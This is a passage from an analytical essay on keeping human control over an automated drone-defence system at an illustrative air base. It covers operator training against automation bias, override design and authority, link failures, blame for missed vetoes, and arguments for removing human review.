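- Measure the skills of supervision directly, with one set of standards, as well as the outcome of the battle.
- Teach operators why the system does something, as well as how to operate it.
- Give them an early understanding of how the system, the crew and higher headquarters fit together.
- Have teams discuss the indirect effects of their actions in scenarios away from the console.
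- Teach crews how to divide up work and communicate, using methods from aviation known as crew resource management.
- Show crews which data and messages they need for an accurate picture of the situation, and where to get them.
- Train people in their crewmates' jobs before they deploy.

Nobody had tested these proposals on Patriot crews when the study appeared. The first proposal looks the most valuable, because without it the Army could not find out whether the other six work. A crew might shoot down every simulated missile while its operator approves each attack without checking, and a score based on the result would not show this.

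### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology provide better evidence on one method, letting trainees see the automation make mistakes. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against readings such as tank levels, but had to click to see each one.

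Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe an earlier experiment in which some trainees saw a diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported that all was well.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault, and got usable results from 23 students. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For 11 of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters told them afterwards how many faults they had found. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 18% of those who had experienced misses in training failed to notice in time, compared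 with 80% of those who had only been warned. The difference is very large, but the percentages appear to represent two people out of 11 and eight out of ten.

The benefit didn't carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid finally gave one, 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault still believed its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. Trainees at the base would therefore need to see the software miss a hostile drone, label a friendly one as hostile and propose the wrong weapon.

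A larger experiment with 88 students supports the general idea. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, made the aid give half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session and the other half a correct one. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had seen it fail earlier, 4.5% followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. The early failure came after training had finished, so this was not a strict replication, but it suggests that seeing an aid fail once can make people more careful for a couple of hours.

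Eleven students in that experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't looked at all the relevant readings. The other five had, but most of them seem to have taken in little of what they saw. An instructor who only checks that operators open the camera picture would miss this problem. It would be better to ask them what the picture showed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews research on both problems and reaches less hopeful conclusions: training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and both problems affect experts as well as novices. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since warnings alone did little and some students still made mistakes after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from 20% to 5% would still be valuable on an air base.

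Seeing failures could also make operators too suspicious. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students' trust dropped sharply after the first failure and recovered only slowly. Students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer to decide, but their mistakes had no real consequences. Instructors should therefore still count wrongly stopped attacks, as testers do.

### Refresher training and loss of skill

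The Berlin experiments show that a refresher can work quickly, but not how often crews need one, because neither experiment tested people again weeks later. In the experiment on missed faults, students with no earlier experience of misses seem to have learned from a single one what the warnings had not taught them. By the second miss, they did almost as well as the others, with 22% failing to notice it.

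An air base could find out by experiment how often operators need refresher training. It might test some operators one month after their course, others after two and others after three, then schedule refreshers before the share of errors they catch falls below the required standard. Each operator should take only one of these tests, because the test itself refreshes the skill. According to Hawley and colleagues, Israeli Patriot operators took periodic hands-on exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. This rule gives operators a reason to keep practising, but it only works if a unit has enough people to replace those who fail.

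Operators need to practice manual skills separately. Hawley notes that loss of basic flying skill is already a significant problem among pilots who rely too much on automation. In an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people had trouble returning to manual control after working with the most automated aid. Operators on the base could spend an hour a week identifying objects with the software's labels hidden, then compare their answers with the labels. This would also help them notice if the labels started to differ from their own answers more often.

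Vigilance is harder to practise. Patriot crews typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment, but according to Drzymala and colleagues, they seldom monitor the system for long periods at home. A busy two-hour simulator session gives them little practice at staying alert at four in the morning. Instructors could run a few full-length night shifts on a simulator and plant one error near the end.

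### Current US practice

The Air Force is developing drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Officials have said that training with them would be virtual, so the drones would fly less and might cost less to maintain. In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026), James Hurley, an Air Force major and F-15 instructor pilot in a test squadron, argues against relying so much on simulators. He thinks simulators are necessary but wants crews to fly with the drones routinely, because real flights involve weather, equipment problems and unexpected behaviour that a simulator cannot fully reproduce.

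Hurley argues from experience and other people's research, and his paper includes no trial comparing the two kinds of training. His point about surprises is convincing, but live flying is a poor way to practise for the worst failures, because nobody can safely let a drone fire at a friendly aircraft to see whether the pilot stops it. Hawley finds a weakness in simulators too, since it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which they most need to step in. Crews therefore need real flights to discover how a system behaves and simulators to practise stopping known kinds of error. The base could combine the two by flying real drones past the radar with the gun disconnected.

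Hurley also wants operators to practise using the exact authority that planners give them. For example, an operator might have to confirm that a target is hostile before a drone fires, and confirm that it is the same target if the drone loses track of it and finds it again. A different plan could add or remove such steps, changing what the operator has to do under stress. A unit that changes its control mode should therefore train its crews in the new mode before using it on operations.

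Like Ding, Hurley wants operators to take part in development and testing. Working repeatedly with early versions also teaches them where a system fails. This is good advice for the people who will write and teach the course, but it can't do much for the thousands of operators who arrive years later.

The US military has also begun to create specialist jobs. In 2024, the Navy introduced a robotics warfare rating, or enlisted occupation, with what it called a "small and selective" first group (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). On 2 October 2026, ten warrant officers graduated from the Army's first course for Robotics Technician Integrators at Fort Bragg (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). They will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician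 job to focus on drone warfare*). The head of Special Forces training says the work takes more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*).

Twenty years earlier, Hawley and colleagues had suggested something similar for air defence, citing the Army's warrant officer pilots, who keep flying and become experts while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. The new technicians could develop the same depth of knowledge if the Army keeps them in the job long enough. But ten advisers cannot replace well-trained operators, because an adviser at headquarters cannot stop an attack that is seconds away.

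More specialist jobs may follow. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November gave the project's leaders until 4 December to direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. The command needs authorisation from Congress and is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. New career fields could stop operators from leaving just as they become proficient. But they could also do little more than rename existing jobs, so qualification standards and time in post matter more than the titles.

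### A syllabus for the base's crews

A syllabus for the base-defence system might divide each operator's hours as follows. All of the hours are illustrative.

| Training | Developmental testing | Operational testing | First fielding | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working the controls | 40 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| How the system fails | 120 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tactical judgement | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
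| Overriding | 20 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Total before qualifying | 200 | 240 | 240 | 230 |
| Refresher training each month | None | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Test crews spend most of their hours with the engineers, learning how the radar, cameras and classifier work and devising ways to make these components fail. They need no separate refresher training because they see the system fail every day. Before they move on, they should turn the most useful failures they found into training scenarios for later crews.

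Crews in operational testing take the course planned for the first units, so that the trial measures how crews with the training used at the base will perform. If a crew misses too many planted errors, the instructors should change the course and test it on a new crew. Extra coaching for the same crew would improve the result without improving the training that later crews receive.

The first units also take that course, along with any corrections from the trials. One of their four monthly training hours should cover reports and recordings from other bases, so that operators at every site can learn from a fault at one. New operators also need several months of supervised shifts, because six weeks of instruction is far too little to make someone an expert.

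Once a system is in wide use, operators train for half as many hours on the controls, assuming that the display has improved. They get more override practice and more refresher training. The initial course is ten hours shorter than in the first units, but training over the first 12 months after qualifying brings the total to 326 hours, compared with 288 in the first units.

If crews spend the eight hours a month on one-hour scenarios with an average of one planted error each, an operator will face 96 planted errors a year, compared with two or three real ones. Some scenarios should contain no error. If each scenario can be used three times, the instructors will need 32 new ones a year, which is a lot for one base but manageable if many bases share them.

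To qualify, an operator might have to stop at least 16 of 20 planted errors in time while wrongly stopping no more than 5% of correct attacks. The errors should include missed drones, wrong labels and confusion about the control mode. An operator who catches 60% of errors on average would reach 16 about 5% of the time. One who averages 80% would fall short about 37% of the time, so the base should allow a second attempt with new scenarios. That would raise the weaker operator's chance of passing to about 10%.

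## Designing the override and deciding who holds it

Even a well-trained operator needs enough time and a working control to stop a wrong attack. Designers and commanders largely decide both before the operator's shift begins.

### A time budget for the base

Suppose the base's radar first detects a drone at 1,500 metres, flying straight in at 30 metres a second, and the defenders must stop it by 300 metres. (All the numbers for the base are illustrative.) The drone covers those 1,200 metres in 40 seconds. The software takes 15 seconds to classify it and the gun takes 5 seconds to aim, which leaves 20 seconds for a person to decide.

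That is just long enough for one careful check, if comparing a label with the camera picture takes 20 seconds, as in the earlier example. When ten drones arrive together, the operator has 2 seconds for each, which is enough to read a label but not to check it. Even if nobody checked any labels, a single gun could aim at only five of the ten drones between classification and the deadline.

Small changes in the drone's speed or detection range greatly affect how much time the operator has. At 60 metres a second, classification and aiming would use all of that time. At the original speed, detecting the drone at 2,100 metres would double the operator's time to 40 seconds, so a better radar might do more for human control than a better display.

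Designers can also let people and machines work at the same time. If the gun aims while the operator decides, the operator gains 5 seconds. If the camera picture appears as soon as the radar detects something, the operator can start looking while the software is still classifying the object. But an already aimed gun will fire as soon as someone approves, so a hasty approval is harder to take back.

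### Who may override

The operator, the crew leader in the same room and a commander at a distant headquarters could each hold override authority. The distant commander may know something the crew does not, for example that a helicopter has just changed its route. But if calling headquarters and explaining the situation takes 30 seconds, the answer will come too late.

Hawley points out that when the Air Force took over the authority to fire Patriots in 2003, it effectively put them out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. The change did no harm only because no more missiles came. A distant commander can do more by passing on information early and deciding where and in which mode the system may operate.

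The operator and crew leader are close enough to stop individual attacks. In the earlier example of a crew trial, operators stopped 70% of wrong attacks in time and wrongly stopped 5% of correct ones. Suppose the crew leader does equally well and the two make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Wrong attacks stopped in time | Correct attacks wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the operator can stop an attack | 70% | 5% |
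| Either person can stop it | 91% | about 10% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 49% | 0.25% |

In practice a second person would help less than this, because both people look at the same display and each may assume the other is checking. Letting either person stop an attack still seems the best rule for a base with friendly aircraft and a village nearby. The crew can reverse a mistaken stop if the drone is still 1,000 metres away, but not if it is about to cross the 300-metre line.

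### Stopping an attack and ordering one

Overriding can also mean ordering an attack that the system rejects, such as when the software labels an object as a friendly drone but the operator is sure that it is hostile. Software will sometimes miss a real threat, so the crew needs some way to fire anyway. But the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading correct data from the ship's computer, so this kind of override needs more safeguards than one that stops an attack.

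Stopping a machine isn't always the safe choice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut them off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Hawley warns that air-defence operators who distrust the automation can make a similar mistake in a mass attack, by supervising it too closely and not letting it operate as freely as the situation requires.

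The effort an override takes could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One person could stop an attack with one press. One person could also order an attack on an object labelled "bird", since shooting a real bird does little harm. Attacking something labelled "friendly drone" or "helicopter" could require both the operator and the crew leader, which would take a few seconds but no phone call. Nobody at the console should be able to lift the block on firing towards the village.

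### Decision leverage points

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", where an operator can influence how the system handles an engagement while it is under way. An operator who disagrees with one step can do little except let the whole process run or take the system out of automatic mode. In a missile attack, leaving automatic mode may be more dangerous than the error.

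*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces this to what human-factors researchers call undisciplined automation. Designers paid little explicit attention to which tasks they were leaving to operators or whether a person could reasonably do them. US air defences have long had to be under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase, and developers accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console.

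The base-defence system could have leverage points throughout the engagement:

| When | What people can do | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a shift | Mark the areas and times of friendly flights | The system needs approval to attack there |
| After detection | Correct a label or protect one object | The system leaves that object alone and keeps defending against the others |
| When choosing a weapon | Send an interceptor drone instead of using the gun | The operator can still call off the attack after launch |
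| Before firing | Veto one attack | The gun holds fire on that object only |
| After launch | Recall the interceptor | The attack ends if the radio link works |

The earliest decisions are often the most useful because people have more time to think. Suppose eight of the ten drones in the time budget come from a direction where no friendly flights are scheduled. The operator can leave those eight to the system and spend 10 seconds on each of the other two. That isn't enough for a full check, but it is much better than the 2 seconds each drone would get if the operator checked all ten. This depends on an accurate flight schedule, and a helicopter that strayed into the cleared area would be in more danger than before.

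An enemy could also learn the system's rules. ARI, quoting Scharre, warns that adversaries can manipulate an autonomous system if they can predict its behaviour. If the system never fired into the friendly flight corridor, the enemy would soon send drones through it. Requiring approval for attacks there instead of banning them, and moving the corridor from time to time, would reduce the problem.

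Extra leverage points also give crews more to learn and more to mix up. The Patriot units' improvised use of standby was one such point, and a misunderstanding about it led to the second shootdown. A few controls crews use every week are probably better than many they see only in training.

### The control itself

The stop control should do the same thing in every mode, unlike Patriot's order to ready the launchers. On the base, readying the gun should never count as approval to shoot. If the crew pauses the gun and then releases it, the system should request approval again for every waiting target.

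The display should also show what the weapon is doing, rather than the command it received. At Three Mile Island, Elish writes, workers had left valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators also had to infer the cooling water level from another tank, which misled them. A light on the base's console that comes on when the operator presses "stop" shows only that the button works, so a sensor on the gun should confirm that the gun has stopped.

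The stop control needs its own wiring to the gun so that it still works if the main software freezes. For the same reason, the pilots in the X-62A tests had a safety switch independent of the AI. Pressing the stop control should not bring up an "Are you sure?" prompt, because answering it would use up time in the decision window. The control that orders a rejected attack should have that prompt.

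### Lost, jammed and captured links

If the link between the console and the gun fails in veto mode, the system continues to attack and nobody can stop it, even though no one decided to remove human control.

Under the 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. That rule would let one of the base's interceptor drones finish its assigned attack but not look for another target. It would not save a friendly drone that the operator had chosen by mistake, so the interceptor might also need to break off its attack if it loses contact early in its flight.

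It is harder to decide what the gun should do when its link fails. If it holds fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming or cutting the link. If it keeps firing, the same attack leaves it firing unsupervised while friendly aircraft are nearby. A second cable on a different route and a person at the gun with a manual sight would make either outcome less likely, and they should take priority over any software rule.

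If those fail as well, the gun could fall back on stricter limits that people set in advance. For example, it might attack only objects that come within 600 metres while heading for the base, from directions with no scheduled friendly flights, and for no more than five minutes. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 10 seconds to get from 600 metres to 300, so the gun would have time to aim. But the gun would be operating for a short period without a human in the loop, and under the Pentagon's 2023 rules the base would probably need senior review before using this fallback.

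One of Boardman and McNeish's draft design requirements is that people receive enough information to understand the likely situation during the time the system will be acting without supervision. For example, before a commander allowed the fallback, the software could list every friendly flight due in the next few hours. The drafts put terms such as "sufficient time" in brackets for each project to replace with something measurable, such as a time budget.

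Links between people can fail too. The battery that shot down the Tornado had poor contact with its headquarters, which is probably what FlightGlobal (2004) means by "autonomous mode". A crew that loses contact with headquarters knows less about friendly aircraft, so on the base, a loss of contact could automatically return the system to approval mode.

An enemy who takes control of the override can do more harm than one who jams it. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 directive listed enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. A false "stop" could leave the base defenceless, and a false "approve" could make its gun fire on a friendly helicopter. Systems usually guard against this by making the sender prove who they are, but an operator with 20 seconds to act can't spend 10 of them typing a password. The crew could instead log in at the start of the shift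 and send stop commands over a cable that doesn't leave the base.

Every additional person with a remote override gives an enemy another place to break in. Remote commands should therefore only be able to restrict the system, by holding its fire or returning it to approval mode. Even these commands could help an attacker, so the local crew should see an alert and be able to cancel any remote command that headquarters says it did not send.

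### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress write its five-second minimum into law. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that could not work with any delay.

ARI wants human approval to be the legal default, so that commanders have to justify removing it. This is the best argument for the proposal because it doesn't depend on whether five seconds is the right minimum. ARI accepts that a minimum can't guarantee meaningful oversight, and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the machine.

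To support the number, ARI argues that people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It cites a Canadian report on identifying friendly forces and a driving experiment, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Participants then placed the four or six surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

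Participants' counts of the cars stopped improving measurably at about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars at about 12. Their judgement of speed was still better after 20 seconds than after 12. Nobody watched a five-second clip, so the experiment can't show that five seconds is enough. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single warning time suits every situation, because people need longer in complicated traffic. They also thought their results might underestimate the time drivers need, since the participants knew what they would have to do and had no other task to distract them.

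Other driving research gives mixed support. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving throughout. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite about seven seconds for visually distracted drivers.

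People also vary widely in how quickly they take back control. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, 2017). They advised designing for the whole range rather than the average. A five-second minimum would be too short for many of those drivers.

It is unclear how well the driving studies transfer to air defence. An operator may need less time than a driver, since the operator may already be watching the console, has no steering wheel to take hold of, and can read a drone's speed from the display instead of estimating it. But Lu's participants only had to report where the cars were and how fast they were going, while an air-defence operator has to decide what an object is and whose side it is on, which the display may not show. The studies give good reason to think that two seconds per drone is too little, but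 only weak evidence that five is enough.

The Patriot record doesn't support the proposed minimum either. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, whose account gives no such figure. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry put the time at about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired.

However, the inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting can therefore help even when the operator learns nothing, because it gives the software more data. But the wait would have to be long enough for the aircraft's flight path to change noticeably, and five seconds might not be.

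The exclusion would probably cover Patriot when it defends against ballistic missiles, although ARI relies heavily on Patriot's history to justify the rule. It might well cover the base-defence system too. If it did not, the rule's effect would depend on how the law counted the seconds. If the operator had five seconds for each drone in turn, the 20 seconds available would be enough for only four of the ten. If all ten countdowns ran at once, the operator would have five seconds for all ten drones, or half a second each, and the system would still comply. A better rule would specify how much of the operator's attention each target must get and limit how many attacks the system may propose at once.

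### How authority could change by stage

The base could start by requiring approval of each attack, then move to a veto, and later rely mainly on limits on area, time and target type. The table shows one way to do this.

| Stage | Individual attacks | Limits on area, time and targets | If every link to the gun fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The operator approves each one | The test team sets them for each trial | Hold fire |
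| First fielding | The operator approves each one, and the crew leader can approve a group from a cleared direction | The commander sets them for each shift | Hold fire |
| Wide use with a good record | The system attacks unless the operator or crew leader vetoes it, but needs approval outside the tested conditions | The commander sets them for each shift | Use the stricter preset limits for up to five minutes, then hold fire |
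| Attacks too fast to check one by one | The system chooses among targets within the limits, and the crew stops any attack it can | The commander sets narrower limits that expire after a few hours | Use the stricter preset limits for up to five minutes, then hold fire |

Group approval is a compromise. A crew that had to approve the attack on each drone separately could not handle ten drones in 20 seconds, and it is unrealistic to expect a base to let most of them through because its system is new. The crew leader could approve a group only if the drones came from a direction with no scheduled friendly flights.

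As people lose influence over individual attacks, the limits matter more, and some are more dependable than others. Radar and a clock are enough to enforce limits on area and time, but a limit such as "hostile drones only" relies on the classifier. Limits on size and speed would be safer because radar can measure both fairly directly, but they would not distinguish a friendly drone from a hostile one of the same model.

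Limits should also expire. If the commander does not renew them within four hours, the system should return to approval mode. Otherwise an area that was clear of friendly aircraft on Monday night could still count as clear on Tuesday morning.

Moving to the next stage should depend on both the software's failure rate and how well crews can use their override authority. If vetoes often reach the gun too late in trials, the base is already relying on the limits it sets on the gun, and should set them with that in mind. Whether the base should ever give up the veto is a separate decision.

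### Blame for failing to override

An operator with the authority to stop an attack is an obvious person to blame when nobody stops it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

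Elish's examples include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash. Investigators asked whether the driver had been watching a phone, and when Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges. The driver may well have deserved some blame, but Uber had given that person a job that people are known to do badly.

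Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the public blame fell on the machine. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because investigators had spent months investigating the cause before the cases became widely known. Military operators are less likely to have either protection, because a display usually shows them something and a shootdown makes news at once.

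The US investigation of the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, also involving a Patriot, the Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley blames on hindsight bias. The board knew that the target was a friendly aircraft when it judged whether the evidence had been good enough to abort.

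Hawley, like Ding, traces the crews' mistakes to much earlier decisions, but spreading responsibility across 25 years can leave nobody responsible. An operator who watched a film instead of acting on a clear warning, despite having enough time and a working control, should be held responsible.

Crew trials offer a fairer standard than hindsight for judging an operator who misses an error. If trained crews stopped only 70% of planted errors in time, the officials who approved the system knew, or should have known, that crews would miss about three in ten. One miss under similar conditions is consistent with that rate, and the officials who accepted the rate are responsible for it. An investigation should start by reconstructing what the display showed and how long the operator had, then put other crews through the same events without telling them the outcome. If most of them also let the attack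 go ahead, punishing the operator won't prevent the next accident.

A legal minimum decision time could make operators more likely to be blamed unfairly. According to Elish, regulators certify an aircraft autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. If the law required five seconds, a weapon's maker could similarly argue that its system had given the operator the required time. The law would need to state that meeting the minimum does not prove that the operator had a real chance to intervene.

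Blame also affects how operators use the override. If the base punishes them only for failing to catch the system's errors, they will veto anything doubtful and let hostile drones through. They will stop using the veto if only mistaken vetoes are punished. The commander could promise not to punish anyone for a veto made in good faith, and still review every veto to find out whether the operator, the display or the software was at fault.

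## When humans should be removed from the decision

An operator whose veto almost never arrives in time rarely protects anyone and mostly gives investigators someone to blame. A commander can either improve the veto or stop relying on it. The second option could mean that operators are no longer expected to review each attack but still have a stop control on the console, or it could mean disconnecting that control as well, which takes the human out of the loop. Most arguments for removing people make a much stronger case for ending the reviews than for disconnecting the control.

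### Speed, numbers and broken links

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for speed on a podcast in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the US has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

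Ninety seconds is plenty of time to press a stop button, and it is longer than the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado. Michael argues more convincingly that an operator may not be able to tell by eye what the weapon is aiming at. An operator who sees only the software's track of the missile has nothing to check it against, however much time they have. Michael also thinks the risk is low because the interception would happen in space, where there is little else to hit.

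Some attacks are too fast even for a well-informed operator. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, even when paying perfect attention. On the base, large numbers of drones would bring an operator to that limit. Ten drones left the operator 2 seconds for each in the earlier time budget. Fifty would leave 0.4 seconds for each, which is less than the reaction time alone. The base would need 50 operators to give every drone a 20-second check. (All the numbers for the base are illustrative.)

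A live veto also needs a working link between the operator and the weapon. Requiring a live veto would rule out Horowitz's imagined air-to-air missile, which works out of radio contact, and would give enemies more reason to jam the radios of other weapons. This is a strong argument against requiring a live veto for weapons that travel far from their operators, but a weak one for a gun inside the base's fence, where adding a second cable is much better than giving up the veto.

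Machines also don't get tired or fear for their lives. In April 1994, two US F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. One controller on a US radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane did not know this. Cummings reports that one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident, and cites research showing that people under time pressure overlook relevant information.

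The Black Hawk case shows that human approval guarantees very little, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. An autonomous fighter would also have fired if it had lacked the same flight information and its classifier had confused Black Hawks with Hinds.

### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising it

Cummings concludes that "meaningful human control" is an ill-defined goal and may be a distraction. A pilot who releases a bomb is also flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles under severe stress, so the chance to call off the attack may be of little use. Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points well before the attack.

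A senior decision maker, advised by lawyers, would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for striking it. Separately, the weapon's maker and the military would have to prove that the weapon is better than people in similar circumstances at identifying targets, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. If a weapon could pass, Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

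In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard. It compares the ground below with a stored digital map and can hit a building more than 1,000 miles away, more accurately than a pilot could. But few targets are both fixed and well mapped. In 2019 Cummings judged that machine vision was far too unreliable for moving targets and would remain so in the near future. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so that judgment needs to be retested, though the proposed standard doesn't depend on it.

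A certified target can still be the wrong one. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The planners had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but their maps were faulty and their review missed the mistake. The bombs hit the location the planners had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference. Cummings replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for such an error. That accountability matters, but it would not have prevented the deaths.

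Certifying a weapon is hard too. Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something, and that the makers of self-driving cars and surgical robots have not solved the problem either. Comparing the weapon with people also requires measuring how often people make mistakes in the same conditions. If crews do badly, "better than a human" could be a fairly low standard. Cummings would give makers a stronger reason to test by ending the US policy that protects them from liability for battlefield accidents.

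Cummings presents certification as an alternative to human control, but a certified weapon can still have a stop control. Whether it should have one depends on whether people would use it well.

### Whether a human check improves a good system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. If the same is true on the base, a crew's checks would help while the classifier is immature and do harm once it outperforms the crew.

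*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, which updates itself using AI agents that search for experiments and extract the results. It covers generative AI, while the earlier work covered mostly other kinds. The paper reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

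This is the best general evidence that a veto can make a good system worse, but it shouldn't be applied directly to weapons, for several reasons. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The comparison is also demanding, because it judges the combination against whichever performer did better in the experiment, and a commander has to choose before seeing the results. Luck helps decide who does better, so a combination that was truly as good as the better performer would still tend to look slightly worse.

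The average also combines tasks and outcomes in which some mistakes are much more serious than others. An operator who wrongly stops ten attacks and saves one helicopter has reduced the system's accuracy, but most commanders would accept that trade.

Human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. The result still favours letting the base's software deal with drones from cleared directions while the operator examines the few doubtful objects, rather than having the operator repeat the software's work on every object.

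### When a veto is worth having

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method uses the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures happen. The same reasoning can test whether an operator should be able to veto a system's decisions.

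Let *p* be the share of proposed attacks that are wrong. The operator stops a share *c* of the wrong attacks in time and mistakenly stops a share *f* of the correct ones. *W* is the cost of a wrong engagement, and *M* is the cost of failing to attack something hostile. The veto pays if

*p* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

In other words, the errors caught, multiplied by their cost, must exceed the correct attacks stopped, multiplied by theirs. Two illustrative cases, each with 10,000 proposed attacks, give very different answers:

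| | Early system | Mature system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong attacks proposed | 500 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Wrong attacks the operator stops | 300 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Correct attacks the operator stops | 950 (10%) | about 200 (2%) |
| How many times costlier a wrong engagement must be than a missed one | about 3.2 | about 67 |

The operator of the mature system stops a much smaller share of correct attacks, yet the veto is about 21 times harder to justify because there are now 999 correct attacks for every wrong one, compared with 19 before. Even a low rate of mistaken vetoes can therefore stop many correct attacks for each wrong one prevented.

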